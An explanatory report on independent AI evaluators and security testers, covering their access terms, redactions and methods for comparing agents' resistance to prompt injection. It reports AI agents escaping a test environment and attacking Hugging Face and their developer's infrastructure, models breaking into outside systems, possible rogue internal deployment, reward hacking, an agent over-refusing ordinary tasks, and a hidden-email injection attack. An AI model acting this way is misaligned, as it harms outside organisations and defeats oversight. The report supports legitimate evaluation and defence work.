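# Independent AI Security Providers: Testing, Monitoring, Incident Investigation and Checking Vendor Claims

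## What independent AI security providers are and what they add to a platform's own controls

Independent AI security providers are organisations that examine AI systems they neither build nor control. They test models before and after release, monitor systems in use, investigate incidents, and check companies' claims about the safety of their products. In this field, "security" covers attacks on an AI system, theft of the system, and harm the system causes without any attacker, such as deleting files nobody asked it to touch.

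Until recently, few people outside the industry had heard of these organisations. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea (CNBC, 2026). Executives of six technology companies then signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

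Large developers already check their own systems, with more staff and better access than outsiders usually have. The case for independent providers therefore depends on what those internal checks don't cover.

### Who checks, and what they check

Many industries sort checks by who carries them out. In first-party checking, the maker examines its own product. In second-party checking, a customer or someone acting for the customer examines it, as when a bank attacks a coding assistant before buying it. In third-party checking, the examiner is neither the maker nor a user. An assessor from outside a company can still have a stake in its success. For example, Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards, and it pays for the work. NPR noted that Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its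 AI tools to businesses.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes definitions for four terms used to describe this work. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

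Much of the difficulty comes from agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or business software. The model itself only produces output. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools and memory, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results. A test result therefore applies to a specific combination of model and harness, since the same model may fail a task with one set of tools and complete it with another. A transcript is the record of a single run, and contains the inputs, the actions and, where the company makes it available, the model's written reasoning.

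In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a stranger's email with hidden text that tells the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the model doesn't clearly separate instructions it should trust from data it should only process. It can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot, because the agent may send the emails rather than just give a bad answer.

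A platform-native control is any safeguard, log or monitor that the AI developer or the company running the agent builds and operates itself.

### Four kinds of provider

The best-known providers are research groups, most of them non-profit. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests of AI. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Redwood Research works on the same danger. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave.

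Commercial testers often sell their services to the developers whose models they test. Irregular focuses on what models can do in cyberattacks, while Gray Swan focuses on breaking through a model's safeguards. Vals AI measures how well models perform tasks from law, finance and software development. Inc. Russia reported that Vals AI keeps its test material secret because developers can train their models on the answers to published tests.

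A third group, which includes Zenity and Noma Security, sells monitoring software that a business connects to the agents its staff use. The software records what the agents do and flags or stops risky actions. The buyer is the business that deploys the agent, so the work is closer to second-party checking.

Audit and certification bodies judge a company or product against a standard. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, develops methods for these audits. In one AVERI pilot, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) links certification of AI agents to insurance. Accenture's Faculty works in the same market, with the resources of a large consulting firm.

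### What a platform can do that an outsider usually cannot

A platform's engineers can place controls at every layer of an agent. They can train the model to rank its instructions, so that text from a web page carries less weight than the developer's own rules. They can also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag likely attacks. Some of these classifiers read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, and other monitors check its written reasoning for signs of prompt injection. A tester who works through the public product sees little beyond the final output. A company can close this gap by giving outside testers internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access to internal tools roughly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level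 access*.

The platform can also stop an action before it happens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls the harness a natural point for logging, monitoring and enforcement because every action passes through it. An outside tester reports a dangerous action after it has happened, and a monitoring company can block one only if the customer has routed the agent through its software.

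Some of these blocks do not depend on recognising an attack. The Forum separates probabilistic controls, such as classifiers, which have some chance of catching an attack, from deterministic ones, which hold whatever the model does. If an agent has no permission to send mail outside the company, no hidden instruction can make it forward the inbox to a stranger. A design called CaMeL applies deterministic controls to each step of a task. It turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted language, and a special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules. Text from a stranger's email stays marked as untrusted and cannot silently change the commands.

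Deterministic controls make agents less useful. Practitioners call the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world a "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three is open to the email attack, and one proposed rule is never to grant all three at once. But an assistant that cannot read mail from strangers, or cannot reply to it, is not very useful. An agent can instead ask a person to approve each risky step, but users may click through the requests without reading them.

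The platform's last advantage is that its staff can search traffic from all its customers and notice, for example, the same suspicious text appearing in thousands of unrelated accounts. An outside tester has only its own test runs to search, and a monitoring company has only the logs of the customers who hired it.

The platform is in a better position to stop attacks minute by minute, but its controls may not work as well as its engineers believe. METR describes two exercises from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which an outsider spent three weeks attacking the company's internal systems for monitoring agents. A Redwood Research employee also took part in the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises uncovered several novel vulnerabilities.

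### Where a platform's own controls run out

A platform records only what happens on its own systems, but agents routinely work beyond them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that agents observe and act largely through third-party services. Suppose an agent on one platform reads a supplier's web page, calls a payment service and passes the rest of the job to another company's agent. The first platform has a record of what it sent and what came back, but not of what the second agent did with the request or why. Malicious instructions can also sit in an agent's memory, spread to other agents and take effect much later, when the original source is gone.

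The same problem arises after an incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, each company held only its own part of the evidence. An outsider can combine these parts if both companies cooperate.

An independent provider can study several AI developers at once, which no developer can do itself because none has access to its rivals' unreleased models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with their most capable internal models. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR could do the study only because all four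 companies agreed to take part.

Developers also have a financial reason not to look too hard for faults in their own models, since finding a serious one may delay the release, and they decide how thorough the testing is. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. The financial stakes rose in 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies' public warnings about AI were also a way to set the terms of their own oversight.

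Developers also have good commercial reasons to find faults early, since they lose customers when their products fail, and they spend heavily on doing so. These reasons are strongest for faults that hurt paying customers, and weaker for faults that harm other people or are unlikely to show before the next model replaces the current one. Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too, since many depend on developers for fees, free computing or access.

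Teams also miss some faults without any bad motive, because people who have worked together for years tend to ask the same questions. FAR.AI, a small research non-profit, found one such fault in Google's Gemini model, which refused a direct request to endorse mass violence but would try to persuade users to endorse it. Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI and so isn't a neutral source, reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

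Buyers also struggle to compare vendors because each one measures safety in its own way. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark, and the reports that companies publish with new models can give little detail about their methods. If an agent falls for a given prompt injection once in every 100 attempts, a vendor that counts single attempts will publish an attack success rate of 1 per cent. Another vendor might let the attacker try ten times and count the case as lost if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, that vendor would publish 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, for the same agent. With 100 attempts, the figure is about 63 per cent. All three rates are correct, but a buyer who compares one vendor's 1 per cent with a rival's 9.6 per cent would wrongly conclude that the first agent is safer.

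An outsider that applies the same method to every product removes the confusion that differing methods cause. Brundage and colleagues argue that without such comparisons, careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones make similar claims while spending less.

### The size of the field in late 2026

The organisations expected to do this work are small, though some are growing fast. METR had 20 employees when TIME profiled it in early 2024 and, according to CNBC, fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Its funding has grown much faster. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the coming year. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. These figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out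 a commitment over several years, but money no longer looks like METR's tightest constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers.

Vals AI has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. Inc. Russia puts the headcount at 25 and revenue at eight times the 2025 level, and says developers pay for the tests. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by its users' preferences, announced a larger round of $150 million in January, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Founders Pledge describes much smaller grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, another small non-profit, for work on manipulation by AI systems.

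The business intelligence firm Glass.ai counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports the estimate, which is based on LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Three of the four companies called it too low but offered no figures of their own. Even by that count, the four developers together have more than seven times as many people working on safety as METR has staff.

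The work of outside providers falls into four tasks, and the platform's advantage is greater in some than in others.

| Task | What the platform does | What an outsider adds |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Tests its models throughout development, with full access to their internals and reasoning | Attacks that the company's staff did not think of, and one method for rival products |
| Monitor | Logs every action that passes through its harness and can block an action before it runs | A joint view of agents on several platforms, where the customer connects them |
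| Investigate | Holds the transcripts and can question the staff who ran the system | An account from people who do not answer for the failure, with evidence from other affected companies |
| Verify | Makes the safety claim and supplies the evidence for it | A judgement of that evidence by someone with less to gain from a favourable answer |

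## Agreeing on independence, access and publication before work starts

Anyone can test a chatbot that is already on sale, but an assessor needs the company's permission to study an unreleased model, read agents' transcripts or question the engineers who ran the agents, so the two sides have to agree on terms. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually set these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that a developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR includes its main terms in its reports, so outsiders can compare one engagement with another.

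### Choosing and paying the assessor

The developer normally chooses its outside assessors. Anthropic invited METR to study its internal research data, and OpenAI named four assessors in November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases also approve each member of the research team. A developer with this control can avoid assessors who have judged its rivals harshly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

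On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, in The Straits Times, lists their minimum conditions. No frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models) should own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies and accept no reward that depends on its findings.

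Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture's Faculty the same day. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools, which is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that Accenture is free to work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on any one of them. An assessor that hopes for another contract still has some reason to keep the client happy, even if its fee doesn't depend on the findings.

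METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* page says it accepts free access to companies' models. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits while investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

METR relies on donations, so its critics scrutinise its donors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR depends on money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who put a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle. Protos did not verify the claim, and Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says METR grew out of a research centre led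 by a former housemate of Anthropic's chief executive.

These ties are a good reason for METR to disclose its donors and for readers to be careful with its judgements on Anthropic. But they are not payment for a result, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic might not have wanted. In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

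An assessor can also lose its independence if another company buys it partway through its work. A developer that bought a testing firm would end the firm's independence and might also gain people who know about its rivals' unreleased systems. When the buyer is a consulting or security company, the firm takes on its new owner's commercial relationships, as Faculty's position within Accenture shows. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. A contract could similarly require the assessor to announce any change of owner and to return confidential material if the buyer is a competitor.

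### Deciding what the work covers

A company can allow a thorough investigation of one question while excluding a related one, as in the Hugging Face investigation. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR carried it out, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its scope. OpenAI limited the work to events between 26 June and 13 July 2026, and the investigators had seven specific questions to answer. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Readers can learn a lot from the report about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's repairs are likely to work. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had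 no mandate to check.

With a narrow scope, a small team can finish the job and the company knows what it has agreed to. In September 2026 METR and Anthropic agreed on an eight-week investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Blaze reported that Anthropic left open the possibility of extending it. METR also reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report separately, one on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) and one on automating AI research.

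Readers may wrongly apply a narrow finding to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from studying only one part. For example, a model might pass every test while the company runs a less restricted version internally with weak monitoring. To avoid this error, METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to assess companies rather than individual models, and it plans to repeat the assessment at intervals instead of waiting for the next product release.

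### Getting access, and getting more of it

For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their internal models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. For an earlier METR review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, which allows a reviewer to see what the public version leaves out.

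Assessors rarely know at the start everything they will need, so an agreement should cover what happens when they ask for more. The Hugging Face investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put together the datasets, the company invited them back for two days to clear these up. After they noted in their second report that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set.

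The extra visits changed the investigators' understanding. Agents' messages kept using the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators took to be a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the activity. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for being forthcoming, but they returned at the company's invitation, and a less willing company could have ended their access after the first two days.

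In return for access, an assessor has to protect what it sees. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public information to material that only a restricted group within METR may see. Developers have reason to ask about an assessor's security, because METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public models and later probed its publicly reachable systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

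### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its staff and systems. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and follow the decisions about its release, whereas a visiting team sees a finished model or a set of files. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal six days later, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

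Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said evaluators need, among other things, expertise in how tests go wrong and independence from the company they assess. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six METR researchers received internal tools, company computers and office space, and that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

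Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, whom the banks cannot send away, METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

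Altman also promised employee-like access in September, but the terms OpenAI announced in November look narrower. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, set out the limits:

- METR will work under "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed in October.
- Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. The company can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and selects the staff Apollo may speak to.
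- Transluce will see only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, says it will have "deep access" and will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour.

The four arrangements fall short of the access METR proposed in October. Ideally, under that proposal, outside researchers would have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Goodfire's role creates another problem, because an assessor that helps to correct a model may later have to judge its own work. The four arrangements are still useful. Apollo may learn a good deal from four months inside a company that it could never learn from the public product. But because OpenAI can choose the people and documents, it is harder for assessors to find a problem that the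 company would rather they didn't.

### How much the assessor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The levels rise as the auditor gets more access and relies less on the company's own statements.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Some developers already allow such audits, so it is reasonable to expect others to do the same.

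At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. Moving up from AAL-1 depends largely on the company letting the auditor see more of its records and speak to more of its staff.

At the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important. The paper says neither level is yet technically or organisationally feasible, and calls for research and early trials to change that.

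Suppose a company claims it logs everything its internal agents do. An AAL-1 auditor might read the company's description of the logging system and test it on one product. An AAL-2 auditor might inspect the logs, interview engineers and look for agents that other teams run outside the system. To reach AAL-4, an auditor would also have to show that the company had not edited the logs or left out any of its machines, even though the company controls the machines and the software that produces the evidence.

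The Hugging Face investigators had a mild form of this problem. They could spot gaps in the transcripts and ask OpenAI to fill them, but they worked throughout from data OpenAI had collected. METR's access at Anthropic appears to fit AAL-2, since the team can look across the company and speak to its staff. However, the team still uses Anthropic's computers and tools, and it cannot examine some subjects.

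### Redactions, vetoes and withdrawal

A company with a veto can stop a report from being published. A redaction right is weaker because it only lets the company remove parts of the text, but those parts may be the most important.

METR has been moving away from letting companies veto its reports. Some of its earlier agreements required the company's approval for evaluation reports. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could not veto the public report, and received a draft a week before publication for information only. METR disclosed that each company could still withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company that expected to look bad could therefore have left without readers knowing it had taken part.

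In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except an outline of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text. Readers could still follow most of the argument without the missing quotations.

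The redactions were more serious in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration down.

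METR had secured one protection in advance, the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR links this protection to a statement of 14 October 2026 on its approach to risk assessment. It used the right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

| METR engagement | Subject and time | What METR received | The company's power over the report |
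|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Agents used inside four companies, 16 February to 16 March | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information on their use and monitoring | No approval of the report; could redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw silently |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Agents' behaviour in one incident; six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 agent messages and files, free use of models | Could redact any non-public information except an outline of scope and terms |
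| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | About 11 weeks of data, mid-August to late October | Sensitive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, November 2026 | One section of the August Risk Report | A private version of the Risk Report and other non-public data | Same redaction terms; METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
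| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Company computers, internal tools and conversations with staff | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance |

The table draws on METR, Wijk and colleagues, Infobae, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The period covered by the acceleration study comes from Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

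Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

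Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had already argued the opposite in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that talk of auditing is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. In her view, researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

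Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different kinds of evidence. A recipe for faster training may well be dangerous to publish. It is harder to justify removing a result that helps other researchers judge METR's reasoning without helping them build anything. The terms for METR's embedded team are better because they name in advance the categories of information that can be redacted. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. METR is also allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. McCandlish said the November study began well before that arrangement and was separate from it.

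### After an unfavourable finding

When participation is voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one. METR admits that this affects its work. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report* and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The Hugging Face investigators were aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. Both groups say they stand by their conclusions.

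An agreement can reduce this pressure by settling the company's right of reply before anyone knows the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. They also want the company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, to receive the full report even when the public gets a shortened one, which means a board that reads the full version can't later claim it didn't know the findings.

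Anthropic's response to the November study was fairly open. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis and new safety measures, though METR had no way to require either.

### When employees talk to outsiders

Access to staff is of little use if employees are unsure what they may say. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026 was partly about this question. The fullest account of both sides is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

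On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the private messaging app Signal.

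OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It also said it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal for work, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

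The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sending it. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR's investigators, and he says he warned internally that they would not get enough access. He calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

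OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke its rules or whether the rules were a pretext. Either way, other staff are affected. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. An assessor therefore needs to agree with the company, before the first interview, on which channels staff can use, which subjects are off limits and who can approve an exception, and to ask the company to tell its employees the same terms.

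## Testing rival products under the same conditions

An outside tester can tell buyers which of several rival products is hardest to attack, which vendors' own documents rarely show. VentureBeat compared what four AI developers had published about prompt injection and found that they differed in what they tested and how they reported it. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 came partly from Gray Swan's attacks and partly from an internal test with 129 browser environments. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 reported an internal test of connectors, which link the model to other software.

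A common-condition test gives rival products the same tasks, attacks, settings, time limits and scoring rules, much as independent laboratories have long done for antivirus programs. AI agents are harder to compare because each comes with its own tools and may act differently each time it runs. The tester also has to make several choices, some of which can change the ranking.

### Designing the test

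The tester first states who the attacker is, what the attacker can see and change, and what counts as harm. A good example is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and several developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Entrants controlled part of one item the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. They could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian, Lin and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

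The tester then fixes the version and settings of each product and records them with the date. Identical settings aren't always possible. The Arena's organisers switched off written reasoning, or "thinking", but left it on for three of the 13 models. One of these, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came last. Thinking probably wasn't the cause, because in a later rerun of saved attacks, fewer succeeded against the thinking version of another model, Kimi K2, than against the ordinary version (30 against 35 per cent). But some of the models that ran without thinking might resist attacks better in normal use than they did in the Arena.

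The tasks should be new to every vendor, since a developer can train its model on tasks it has seen. They should also look like real work. For the Arena, the organisers copied open-source software projects and started some tasks partway through conversations taken from real coding tools.

The choice of harness depends on what the buyer wants to know. Someone building an agent from a bare model needs a test that runs every model in the same harness, so that differences in the results come mainly from the models. Someone buying a ready-made assistant needs each model tested in its vendor's own harness, because that compares the finished products, including any protections the vendors have added.

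Each product also has to face the same number of attack attempts, from attackers with the same computing power, knowledge and time. Time is often short before a release. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra and that SecureBio received four, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. A rival product tested for the full 20 days would face a harder test and might look worse as a result.

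A product that refuses every request will block every attack, so the test must also include harmless tasks. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), ran 11 models in its own harness and published the results in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On one of its two tests, attacks against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded in 4.6 per cent of episodes. But when nobody was attacking it, Nemotron completed 21.7 per cent of users' tasks, while Reflection's Beam completed 83.3 per cent. According to the report, Nemotron's low attack success rate partly reflects its failure to act at all. In an earlier competition, Gray Swan gave prizes to people who found models refusing legitimate requests.

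The tester should also write the scoring rule before anyone sees a result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, an AI judge counted 19.6 per cent of attacks as successful on average, while a simpler automated check counted 15.4 per cent. The choice of denominator can matter even more. Entrants in the Arena made 271,588 attempts, sent 67,634 of them for judging after seeing how the agent had responded, and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure, which better measures how often an attack works because entrants could hold back attempts they knew had failed.

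Finally, the tester should run each attack more than once. When the Arena's organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

### How many attacks a comparison needs

Suppose a tester makes 100 attacks on each of two products, and six succeed against product A and two against product B. Those numbers are too small to support the claim that A is three times as vulnerable.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice here because it still works when successes are rare. For an observed rate p in n attacks, its limits are:

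(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95 per cent confidence (z = 1.96), the interval runs from about 3 to 12 per cent for A and from about 1 to 7 per cent for B, so both products could have a true rate of 5 per cent. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two products are equal, but a direct comparison is no more conclusive. If the products were equally secure, each of the eight successes would be about as likely to occur with A as with B, and eight tosses of a fair coin split six to two or more unevenly about 29 per cent of the time.

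To plan a larger test, the tester chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and how often the test should detect it. If the true rates are 6 and 2 per cent, a test with 80 per cent power will find the difference four times out of five. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of attacks on each product is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 370

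If 22 of 370 attacks succeeded against product A and seven of 370 against product B, the confidence intervals for the success rates would be about 4 to 9 per cent and 1 to 4 per cent. Detecting a smaller difference requires far more attacks, because halving the gap between two rates roughly quadruples the number needed.

Published results often rest on much less evidence. Gray Swan tested Beam for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating or breaking a rule. In one scenario, Beam stayed within its permitted scope in all five episodes. The Wilson interval for no failures in five runs is zero to about 43 per cent, so a buyer learns little from that result. Reflection's own prompt injection test had 949 attacked episodes per model. A model that failed in none of them probably has a true failure rate below about 0.4 per cent, but only against the attack Reflection used.

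These calculations treat every attack as separate evidence. If a tester makes 370 attacks by rewording ten ideas, the real sample is closer to ten. The report should give the number of distinct tasks and attack methods as well as the number of runs.

### What a persistent attacker can do

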